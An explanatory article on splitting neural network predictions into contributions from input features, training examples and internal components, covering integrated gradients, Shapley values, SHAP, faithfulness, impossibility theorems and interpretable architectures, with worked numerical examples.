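# Decomposing neural network predictions over inputs, training examples and alignments

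## What it means to split a prediction into parts

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which are adjusted during training so that inputs produce the desired outputs. Decomposing a prediction means writing the network's output score as a sum of contributions, each assigned to something a person can inspect: a word of the input, a training example, or a pair of corresponding words in two sentences. Researchers do this to find out why a model gave an answer, to find models that depend on the wrong cue, and to trace errors back to bad data. Interpreting the contributions is usually harder than making them add up to the score, and for most networks the score can be split in more than one way.

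### From an input to a probability

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative first replaces each word with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A representation is the vector that a network computes for a word, a sentence or an image at some layer. The network uses the last representation to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, usually as a weighted sum. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

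Decompositions usually target the logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction over its inputs, defines the quantity to explain in a multi-class problem as the score before softmax. Probabilities are awkward to add because the same change in logit can change the probability by different amounts. With two classes, adding two to the positive class's logit raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if the logits start equal, but only from 0.88 to 0.98 if the positive class is already two ahead.

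Many networks, including the transformers behind current language models, also contain attention. For each word, an attention step compares the word's representation with those of the other words, turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from those words. If two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the first word contributes (0.75, 0) and the second (0, 0.5), giving an average of (0.75, 0.5). The average can be split by word in this way as long as the weights are fixed. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) presents a method that holds the weights at the values they took for the given input, so that every score splits additively over the parts of the network that fed into it. But the weights also depend on the words, so a split with frozen weights leaves out some of each word's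 influence.

### Where the split is exact

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. With weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, the contributions are 6 and −4, so the score is 2. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes the weight, which describes the model in general, from the weight times the input, which describes one prediction.

Even these numbers rest on a comparison with zero. Measure from the inputs (1, 1) instead, where the score is 1, and the contributions become 4 and −3, which sum to the difference between 2 and 1. The reference input is the baseline, and how to choose one is a dispute of its own. In general, for an input *x* with *d* parts and a baseline *x′*, an additive decomposition is a set of attributions φ₁ to φ_d such that

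φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Sarpong and Commey call this the closest thing the field has to a universal target. It is a weak requirement, though, because 100 and −98 also add up to 2. In the linear model, the weights exclude such a split, but a nonlinear model needs a further rule.

### Why a product has no single correct split

Suppose the score is the product of the two inputs, again 3 and 4, with a baseline of zeros. The score is 12. Setting either input to zero lowers the score by 12, so the two removals together account for 24, twice the score. If we instead start from the baseline and restore the inputs one at a time, the one restored first adds nothing and the other adds 12, which gives (0, 12) or (12, 0) depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives (6, 6), and all three of these pairs sum to 12.

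Predictions are difficult to split when they involve interactions, which are effects that two or more parts have only together. An additive decomposition must divide each interaction among the parts, but the function doesn't determine how. Equal shares seem fair for a plain product, but less fair for x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, an example from *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023). When both inputs are 2, Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all orders in which the parts can be added, give each input half of the total. Integrated gradients, which adds up the function's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives the first input 100/101 of the total.

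Such choices can reverse the answer to the question a user most wants settled. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works out the attributions for the function x₁ + x₁x₂². Put in x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 and the score is 20. Integrated gradients assigns 8 to the first input and 12 to the second; Shapley values assign 11 and 9. So which input mattered more? It depends on the method, and neither method has made a mistake. (Multiplying each input by the slope at that point, a cheaper recipe, gives 20 and 36, which do not even add up to the score.)

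Words often interact. In "not good", the negative judgement comes from the two words together, yet a decomposition over words has to give each of them a number. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that additive explanations absorb such joint effects into the values of single features, so users may think the model evaluated each feature independently. Attribution methods also disagree on practical tasks, not only on contrived functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features.

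### Words, stored examples and matched pairs

The most obvious way to split a prediction is over the parts of the input. In a film review, for example, "dull" might lower the positive logit by 1.5 while "charming" raises it by 2. The score can also be written as a weighted sum over a support set, which is a stored set of reviews with known labels. A hostile review of another film then supplies part of the negative score. In a translation model, the natural unit is often a matched pair of words, such as French *chien* and English *dog*. The pair has a large weight in an alignment, which is a table that links each word of one sentence to the words of the other.

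People ask three questions about a decomposition, whatever its units: how the score can be written as a sum, what would change if a part were removed, and which computation the network ran. They often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. In the linear model, the answer to all three involves the same number. The 6 is a term in the sum, the score drops by 6 when the first input is set to zero, and the model computes the 6 by multiplying 2 by 3.

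In the product, the answers differ. The first input's share of the sum may be 6, but removing it lowers the output by 12. The effect of removal also depends on what replaces the missing part. The gap is wider still for a training example, because removing it means retraining the network without it, and the effect of that need not match the example's share in a weighted sum. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on inferring one answer from the other. It covers methods whose attributions add up to the score difference and are linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family based on Shapley values, both qualify. For moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the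 model behaves, though the theorem doesn't show that this always happens. The paper sensibly advises stating the task exactly, after which simply running the model many times on altered inputs may beat a more elaborate attribution.

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. To obtain the product of 3 and 4, one network could multiply them, while another could compute ((3 + 4)² − (3 − 4)²) / 4, which is (49 − 1) / 4, also 12. Integrated gradients has to give both networks the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the standard axioms. It is a reasonable requirement for an account of a function, but no method that satisfies it can reveal which of the two calculations a network used.

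Even looking inside a network can leave more than one explanation of how it computes its output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every sub-network linking inputs to output, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, consistent with the neurons' actual values, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible.

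Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000, although training a network on several gates at once reduced it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the circuits in a large language model to check whether the result holds there. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also leave open the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model does and helps people control it.

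### Fidelity and faithfulness

Some explanations replace the network with a simpler model that imitates it. Fidelity is how often, and on which inputs, the imitation gives the same output as the network. An imitation that assigns the same class as the network to 96 of 100 reviews has a fidelity of 96% on those reviews. It also matters whether the other four were borderline cases or ones where the network was confident.

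Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, as opposed to how plausible it looks. Most readers will accept the word "dull" as the explanation for a negative classification, even if the network relied on the length of the review. An explanation can also have high fidelity without being faithful. A table listing every input with the network's answer would imitate the network perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. Researchers use the term loosely. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) defines "faithfulness" as the share of nearby points on which a simple model's output matches or is close to the network's, which is fidelity in the sense above.

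Measuring faithfulness is much harder than measuring fidelity. Researchers can inspect every multiplication in a network, but they cannot directly observe which short description of billions of them is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of natural language explanations examine only outputs, and so measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also uses only outputs, because it holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a useful requirement, but an explanation can meet it and still be wrong about the mechanism.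 For example, someone who believes that a network multiplies two numbers directly will predict every output correctly even if the network computes the product using squares.

### Parameters that the outputs do not determine

It is hard to explain a prediction by reading the parameters because different parameter values can give identical outputs, a problem called non-identifiability. For example, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes ReLU(2 × 4) × 3 = 24 for an input of 4. With weights of 20 and 0.3, it contributes ReLU(20 × 4) × 0.3 = 24, and the two versions agree for every other input as well. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections also leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that a layer of *d* hidden neurons has *d*! equivalent orderings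 (3,628,800 for ten neurons) and *d* free scaling factors.

Rescaling and reordering are fairly harmless, since the network still does the same computation with different units and labels. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, apart from these two changes, the network's function does determine some generic parameter settings (generic settings are those outside a negligible set of special cases). So the size of a single weight means little by itself, but that alone does not make the computation impossible to recover. The XOR result is more troubling, because there were still multiple explanations even though the parameters were fixed and known.

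Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, limited his claims because of non-identifiability. He warned that interpreting such networks after the fact has many unresolved difficulties, and said that his own method was not suitable for explaining a model in the formal sense. He proposed matching parts of a new input to similar parts of training examples, which a person can read and whose labels are known. Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022), in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, approximated a transformer's logits with a weighted sum over nearby training examples, fitted to the network's outputs rather than the true labels. Training examples are appealing for this purpose because a labelled sentence, unlike a parameter, has meaning outside the network.

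The move to data only partly avoids the problem, because "nearby" refers to distances between representations, and those depend on the parameters. Suppose a new review has the representation (1, 1) and two stored reviews have (1, 3) and (2, 1). The distances are 2 and 1, so the second review is nearer. If we multiply the first coordinate by ten and divide the weights that act on it by ten, every logit stays the same, but the distances become 2 and 10, and the first review is nearer. The function alone therefore does not determine the neighbours, though in practice training settles on one scale, and researchers can check how well the resulting approximation matches the network.

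### One attribution problem or several

The position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that three research communities have been working separately on the same problem. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores internal pieces of the network such as neurons or layers. In each case, the task is to find a function that scores the chosen elements for a given output. The paper's main evidence is that all three use perturbations, gradients (the slopes of an output or a training error as some quantity changes) and linear approximations.

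| Technique | Input parts | Training examples | Network components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover a patch of an image and rerun (occlusion) | Retrain without one example (leave-one-out) | Restore one internal value in a corrupted run (causal tracing) |
| Gradients | Add up slopes from baseline to input (integrated gradients) | Compare training and test gradients over the course of training (TracIn) | Estimate from gradients the effect of swapping an internal value (attribution patching) |
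| Linear approximation | Fit a linear model to outputs on inputs with parts missing (LIME) | Fit a linear model to outputs of networks trained on different subsets (datamodels) | Fit a linear model to the effects of disabling components (COAR) |

The three areas also share problems. Zhang and colleagues list heavy computation, results that vary with the random seed, and attributions that score well on one evaluation measure and badly on another. They suggest filling gaps in the scheme by applying methods from one area to another. For example, second derivatives, already common for inputs and training data, could be used for components. *ExPLAIND*, a later framework, combines components, data and the course of training in a single analysis.

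The scores are not necessarily comparable, even though the case for shared technique is convincing. Covering a word and rerunning the model tests a finished network, while leaving out a training example produces a different network, so the two scores measure different things even though both come from a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, describing the three types of attribution as complementary and saying that studying only one is not enough to understand a model. Their scheme also has no column for matched pairs, where the weight belongs to the link between two words rather than to either word alone.

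## Integrated gradients and Shapley values for input features

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are the two standard ways of splitting a network's score over its input features (the individual input numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel). They can disagree because integrated gradients moves all the features from their baseline values to their input values together, while Shapley values switch them one at a time.

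### Adding up slopes along a line

The gradient at the input can miss a feature completely when it is used as an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets an attribution of zero, even though f(x) is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

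Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full change in score.

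The attributions always add up in this way, a property called completeness, and the proof is short. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at each point on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the integrated gradients on the right. The argument requires a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and ReLU networks meet that condition despite their kinks.

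The proof holds for any smooth path between the same endpoints. Different paths give attributions with the same total but usually divide it differently among the features, so completeness alone cannot justify the choice of path. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore rely on further axioms, properties they think any attribution method should have. A feature that the function ignores should get zero (the dummy axiom). The method should also be linear and satisfy implementation invariance, which some methods that pass scores back layer by layer violate. All path methods have these properties. The straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry, so that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions.

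The original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients were too strong. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to them and gives four sets of axioms that each single out the method. One set combines linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. But each of these results holds only within a class of methods fixed in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the Shapley value becomes a rival once averages over several paths are allowed.

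### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. To apply it to a network, treat the features as players and let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The attribution for feature *i* out of *n* is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without *i* of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before *i* in a random order. The second is how much feature *i* adds to the score when it joins S. In any one order, these additions sum to the score with all features present minus the score with none, so the features' average additions over all orders have the same sum.

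Shapley showed that his value is the only one that satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity. This is because any v is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which equals 1 when all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. In each game, the dummy axiom assigns 0 to features outside the group, and symmetry and completeness assign 1/*k* to each of its *k* members. Linearity then gives the values for v as the weighted sum of the values for these games. The Shapley value therefore splits a joint effect equally among the features involved.

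Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this theory to unify six existing methods, including LIME, under the name SHAP. All six explain a prediction with a linear function of features that are either present or absent. Lundberg and Lee wanted such explanations to have three properties. The attributions should add up to the prediction (local accuracy), and a missing feature should get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its attribution should not fall (consistency). Only Shapley values have all three properties, so methods not based on them must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency. The theorem takes v as given, but most practical disagreements are about how to choose v.

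### A worked example

The score f = x₁ · x₂² rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), so the attributions to x₁ and x₂ must sum to 1.

For integrated gradients, the line passes through the points (α, α). The slope for x₁ is x₂², which is α² on the line, and the slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which is 2α². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂, which gets twice as much because it appears squared.

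Shapley values depend on only four scores here: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. In either order, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each feature gets an average of 1/2. This calculation never evaluates the function between 0 and 1, so the square has no effect, and x₁ · x₂ would give the same answer.

If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the first feature stays fixed along the line, so integrated gradients gives it 0. The line is now (1, α), and the slope for x₂ is 2α, which integrates to 1, so x₂ gets 1. The Shapley values are also (0, 1), because restoring x₁ changes nothing in either order and restoring x₂ always adds 1. With the baseline (0, 1), both methods give (1, 0).

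The model and the prediction were the same throughout. The baseline, like the rule for sharing joint effects, is therefore part of the question.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, each for a plausible reason. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input and so sets the minimum. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the score stays at 0 unless both features are present. They concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

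### What it means for a feature to be absent

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline, because a black image contains no objects and usually scores near zero. But black pixels in a dark object equal the baseline, so the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero and they get no credit, however much the network relies on them. Sarpong and Commey say a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images, and prefer a blurred copy or an average image. They also cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which zero and average baselines could give opposite signs to most features of the same image. For text, the usual baseline sets every word's vector to zero. No real sentence matches this baseline, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

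Shapley values need a score for every combination of present and absent features, and these scores are harder to define when features are correlated. For example, a model might return x₁ on data where x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. The model's score for the input (1, 1) is 1 and its average score is 0.5, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features. If an absent feature is replaced with values drawn from the data without regard to the other feature, the attributions are (0.5, 0). If the score is instead averaged over cases that match the features still present, knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The attributions are then (0.25, 0.25), so x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

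The first version, called interventional, is better for finding out what the model uses, but it tests the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The second, called conditional, avoids these inputs but mixes facts about the data into its account of the model. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues favour the conditional one for risk management. Software can make it unclear which version is being used. For example, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but then assume independent features to make the calculation practical, which produces interventional values.

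Querying a model on impossible inputs also makes an explanation method easier to deceive. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real data but behave differently on the unnatural inputs that LIME and SHAP use as queries. Both methods then produced innocent-looking explanations.

### The cost of the calculation

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on every subset of the n features. That takes 2ⁿ evaluations, which is about a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. Integrated gradients takes much less computation, because one gradient calculation at each point on the line gives the slopes for all the features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness,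 the exact attributions sum to the true difference, so comparing the computed sum with that difference is a check on the approximation. In the worked example, 50 points give attributions of about 0.343 and 0.687, which sum to 1.03 instead of 1.

People usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. The simplest way is to draw random orders and average the added effects. Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, instead fits a linear model to the scores of many partly masked inputs, giving a mask with *k* of *n* features present the weight

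(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. The weights are infinite for the empty and the full input, so the fit has to match those two scores exactly. In the worked example, the two remaining masks have weight 1/2 and score 0. The regression therefore minimises φ₁²/2 + φ₂²/2 subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, and the solution is again 1/2 each. With all the masks the answer is exact, and with a sample it is an estimate. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to get exact values without going through all the subsets.

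### Finding interactions among many words

A method can give a group of words its own score for their joint effect, instead of dividing that effect among the single words. The Shapley–Taylor index does this for groups up to a chosen size. In the worked example with a baseline of zeros, it assigns 1 to the pair and 0 to each feature alone. Integrated Hessians similarly uses second derivatives to score pairs, and integrated Jacobians adapts the path calculation to compare two inputs. But the number of groups grows quickly. A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

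*SPEX* (2025) gets around this by assuming that only a few groups matter. The method masks different sets of words, runs the language model on each masked text, and treats the output as a function of which words are present. Any such function is a sum of patterns, one for each group of words, with a coefficient for each pattern. The pattern is +1 when an even number of the group's words are present and −1 when the number is odd. This is a Fourier decomposition, the counterpart for present-or-absent features of splitting a sound into frequencies. If the output is 1 only when both "not" and "good" are present, the sum is

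¼ · (1 − p_not − p_good + p_both)

Only four coefficients are non-zero, however long the text. Finding them resembles a problem in channel coding, the theory of recovering messages from corrupted signals. SPEX chooses the masks in advance so that combinations of the outputs mix the coefficients in known ways. When a mixture contains only one large coefficient, the algorithm can identify it, subtract it from the other mixtures and repeat the search.

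The method scales to over 1,000 features. On the Sentiment, DROP and HotpotQA datasets, it outperformed the alternatives at reproducing the model's outputs, choosing influential features to remove and recovering interactions. It can fail if the interactions aren't sparse, and *SPEX* acknowledges that it may still need too many model runs for many uses.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts the number of runs by a factor of ten. It also relies on the fact that when a group of words matters in a language model, smaller groups within it usually matter too. The "not good" formula has this property, since it includes terms for each word alone as well as for the pair. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to the model's outputs on masked texts. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. In its experiments, it reconstructed the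 language model's outputs on masked texts about 20% more faithfully than methods that score only single features, but masked texts are often not normal sentences.

It is less clear whether the interactions mean what a reader would take them to mean. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) evaluates SPEX on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires facts from several documents. It compares SPEX's output with supporting facts marked by human annotators. The annotators marked a flat set of words, while SPEX returns combinations of words, so even a perfect overlap would show only that the model and the annotators picked out the same words, not that the combinations are right.

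### Randomising the weights

One way to test an attribution is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the network's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score may fall only because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues later addressed this objection by retraining the network on the altered images before measuring the loss of accuracy, but their method requires a new training run for each measurement.

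Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested a more basic requirement, that an explanation of a trained network should change if the training is undone. In one test, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could not learn any real connection between images and classes. The most striking failure was guided backpropagation, which makes cleaner-looking maps by discarding negative gradients as it works back through the ReLUs. Randomising the weights left its maps looking much the same, so they cannot have shown what the network had learned.

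Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients and the plain gradient as passing both tests. They have no result for SHAP or LIME. Passing doesn't show much, because a map can depend on the weights and still be useless for the task at hand. A map from a method that passes can also mislead readers. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so with a black baseline the map tends to retain some of the picture's outline whatever the weights are. A bird's outline in the map is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised a bird.

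### What an attribution cannot reveal

The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) are a more serious challenge because they hold even for perfectly computed attributions. They concern predictions about nearby inputs, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score or whether changing it would have any effect.

A feature's attribution can differ from the effect of changing that feature slightly, even when the model has only one feature. Let x be an applicant's savings, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. Under model A, the loan score is x/2. Under model B, it is 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x from there on. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give savings an attribution of 1 in both. But saving a little more raises the score under A and lowers it under B. Under a third model, the score climbs to 1 at x = 1 and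 returns to 0 at x = 2, so savings get an attribution of 0 even though any small change in them affects the score.

The theorem extends this to many features under fairly mild conditions. Besides completeness, the method needs only a weak form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature must get the attribution it would have had on its own. The baseline must have some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include any local behaviour of interest, extended piecewise linearly elsewhere, as the class of reasonably sized ReLU networks is. Under these conditions, for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model has both.

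It follows that no test using only the attribution can beat random guessing, in the worst case, at telling models in which a feature matters from models in which it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a test's chances of a correct verdict on the hardest model of each kind add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves with 0.5 on each. The plain gradient, by contrast, can show perfectly whether a feature matters for small enough changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

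This worst case might not be typical of trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient *a*. They show that under certain baselines the attribution differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds, sampled 20 test examples, and measured the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both at choosing which way to change a feature and at detecting whether it mattered. The gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME could do better on tables, but no method did better than guessing on images. The image result is perhaps less damaging than it sounds,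 because the experiments treated single pixels as features and people usually read attribution maps by region, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

Other impossibility results have different causes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that its own result is more pessimistic, because a single group of correlated features can make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead, and proves a positive result for this approach. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns feature rankings across equally good models. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs, so it can't be stable unless it leaves the pair unranked. The four-line proof has been checked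 by computer.

One possible reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that attributions answer a narrower question than the one in the theorem. The 1/3 in the worked example is a correct statement about how the score builds up as both features rise together from zero. It was never a forecast of what happens when x₁ changes alone. Sarpong and Commey take roughly this view of failures in general, tracing them to questions that a method was not designed to answer. (They also summarise the theorem as showing that no method can have a few reasonable properties at once, which is looser than what Bilodeau and colleagues prove.)

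The reply is correct, but it is a large concession, because many people use attributions to answer exactly the questions that the theorem covers. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome for patients. That inference is unsafe in general, and running the model with the criteria changed would test it directly.

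Attributions are more useful as leads that someone then checks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and saw that several atoms received identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed identically. In a network that classified questions, the attributions showed that the name "charles" triggered yes/no answers. A developer can check this by changing the name and rerunning the network.

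### What to report with an attribution

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey turn these dependencies into a ten-item checklist. They illustrate it with short sample reports, including one on integrated gradients for an image classifier.

| What to state | Sample report |
|---|---|
| Model and score | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; logit of the predicted class |
| Features, grouping and display | Individual pixels |
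| Baseline | A heavily blurred copy of the image |
| Meaning of absence | The pixel takes its value from the blurred copy |
| Path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms satisfied | Sensitivity, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, symmetry |
| Approximation error and randomness | Below 1%, judged against 2,000 steps |
| Randomisation check | Passed as successive layers were randomised |
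| Faithfulness or stability measure | One of each, with the settings used |
| Known failure modes | Flat regions of the network; unnatural images along the path |

The checklist is a proposal. Its first five items determine what the numbers mean. Without the baseline, for instance, a reader of the worked example could not tell whether (0, 1) and (1/3, 2/3) were conflicting claims about the model or answers to different questions. The later items concern how far to trust the numbers, but a study could complete all ten items and still draw the kind of conclusion that Bilodeau and colleagues rule out. Sarpong and Commey also recommend holding the score, features, baseline and treatment of absence fixed before reporting that two methods disagree. Otherwise, the disagreement may reflect these settings more than the network.

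## Tracking each word's contribution through the layers

Integrated gradients and Shapley values treat the network as one function and compare an input with a baseline. Other methods split the representation at every layer into contributions from each word, so they can also show where the network combines the contributions of "not" and "good". These methods need a rule for splitting the output of each kind of layer, and most nonlinear layers allow more than one rule.

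### A recurrent network with an exact split

One way to avoid choosing rules is to build a network that has no nonlinear layers. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, did this for a recurrent network, which reads a text one character at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state. Their network (ISAN) stores a separate matrix W and vector b for each character of the alphabet. On reading the character xₜ, it computes

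hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

Each character adds its own vector b to the state, and the matrices of all later characters multiply that vector. A final matrix turns the state into logits for the next character. Every step is linear once the text is fixed, so each logit is exactly the sum of one term per earlier character, a term for the starting state, and a constant.

For example, suppose the network reads words instead of characters and its hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. Let "not" have W = 1 and b = 1, and let "good" have W = −3 and b = 2. After "not", the state is 1. After "not good", it is −3 × 1 + 2 = −1, where "not" contributes −3 and "good" contributes 2.

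The term for "good" is 2 whatever comes before it. The term for "not" is 1 on its own and −3 when "good" follows, so in this architecture a joint effect is always counted in the earlier word's term. Even here, a word's term can differ from the effect of removing the word. The term for "good" is positive, but deleting "good" raises the state from −1 to 1 because it also removes the matrix that reversed the sign of "not".

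Foerster and colleagues trained the network on Wikipedia text and examined its prediction after "annual reve". The next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The terms from "reve" alone favour "r", and adding the terms from "annual" changes the prediction to "n". In this case the sum does show the effect of removing "annual", because the word comes first and the analysis starts from a hidden state of zero, so deleting it removes its terms and changes no others.

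Adding the terms for a word's letters also gives a contribution for the whole word. In one sentence, "was" and "higher" contributed strongly to the letters of "than". On average, contributions faded quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Predictions improved as Foerster and colleagues let the network use more past characters, up to ten, and then levelled off.

The exact split did little to hurt prediction on the Wikipedia text. With about 1.28 million parameters, the ISAN scored 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.59 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with gates that control what it retains. But on a larger and more varied text collection the ISAN did worse, scoring 1.36 bits against 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. It also needs a matrix for every input symbol, which is manageable for 27 characters but not for a vocabulary of 50,000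 words.

### Exact sums with learned coefficients

Pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, keep the nonlinear layers and make only the last step a readable sum. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, define the output as

ŷ = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ

where the zᵢ are features that a person can interpret, such as pixels, and the πᵢ(x) are coefficients that a neural network computes afresh for each input x. The contribution of pixel *i* is πᵢ(x) · zᵢ, and the contributions add up to the score by construction.

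Many different explanations can satisfy this constraint. If an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and the score is 3, the coefficients could be (3, 0) or (0, 3). The network computes each coefficient from the whole image, so it could detect an object in one corner and assign the large coefficients to pixels in another.

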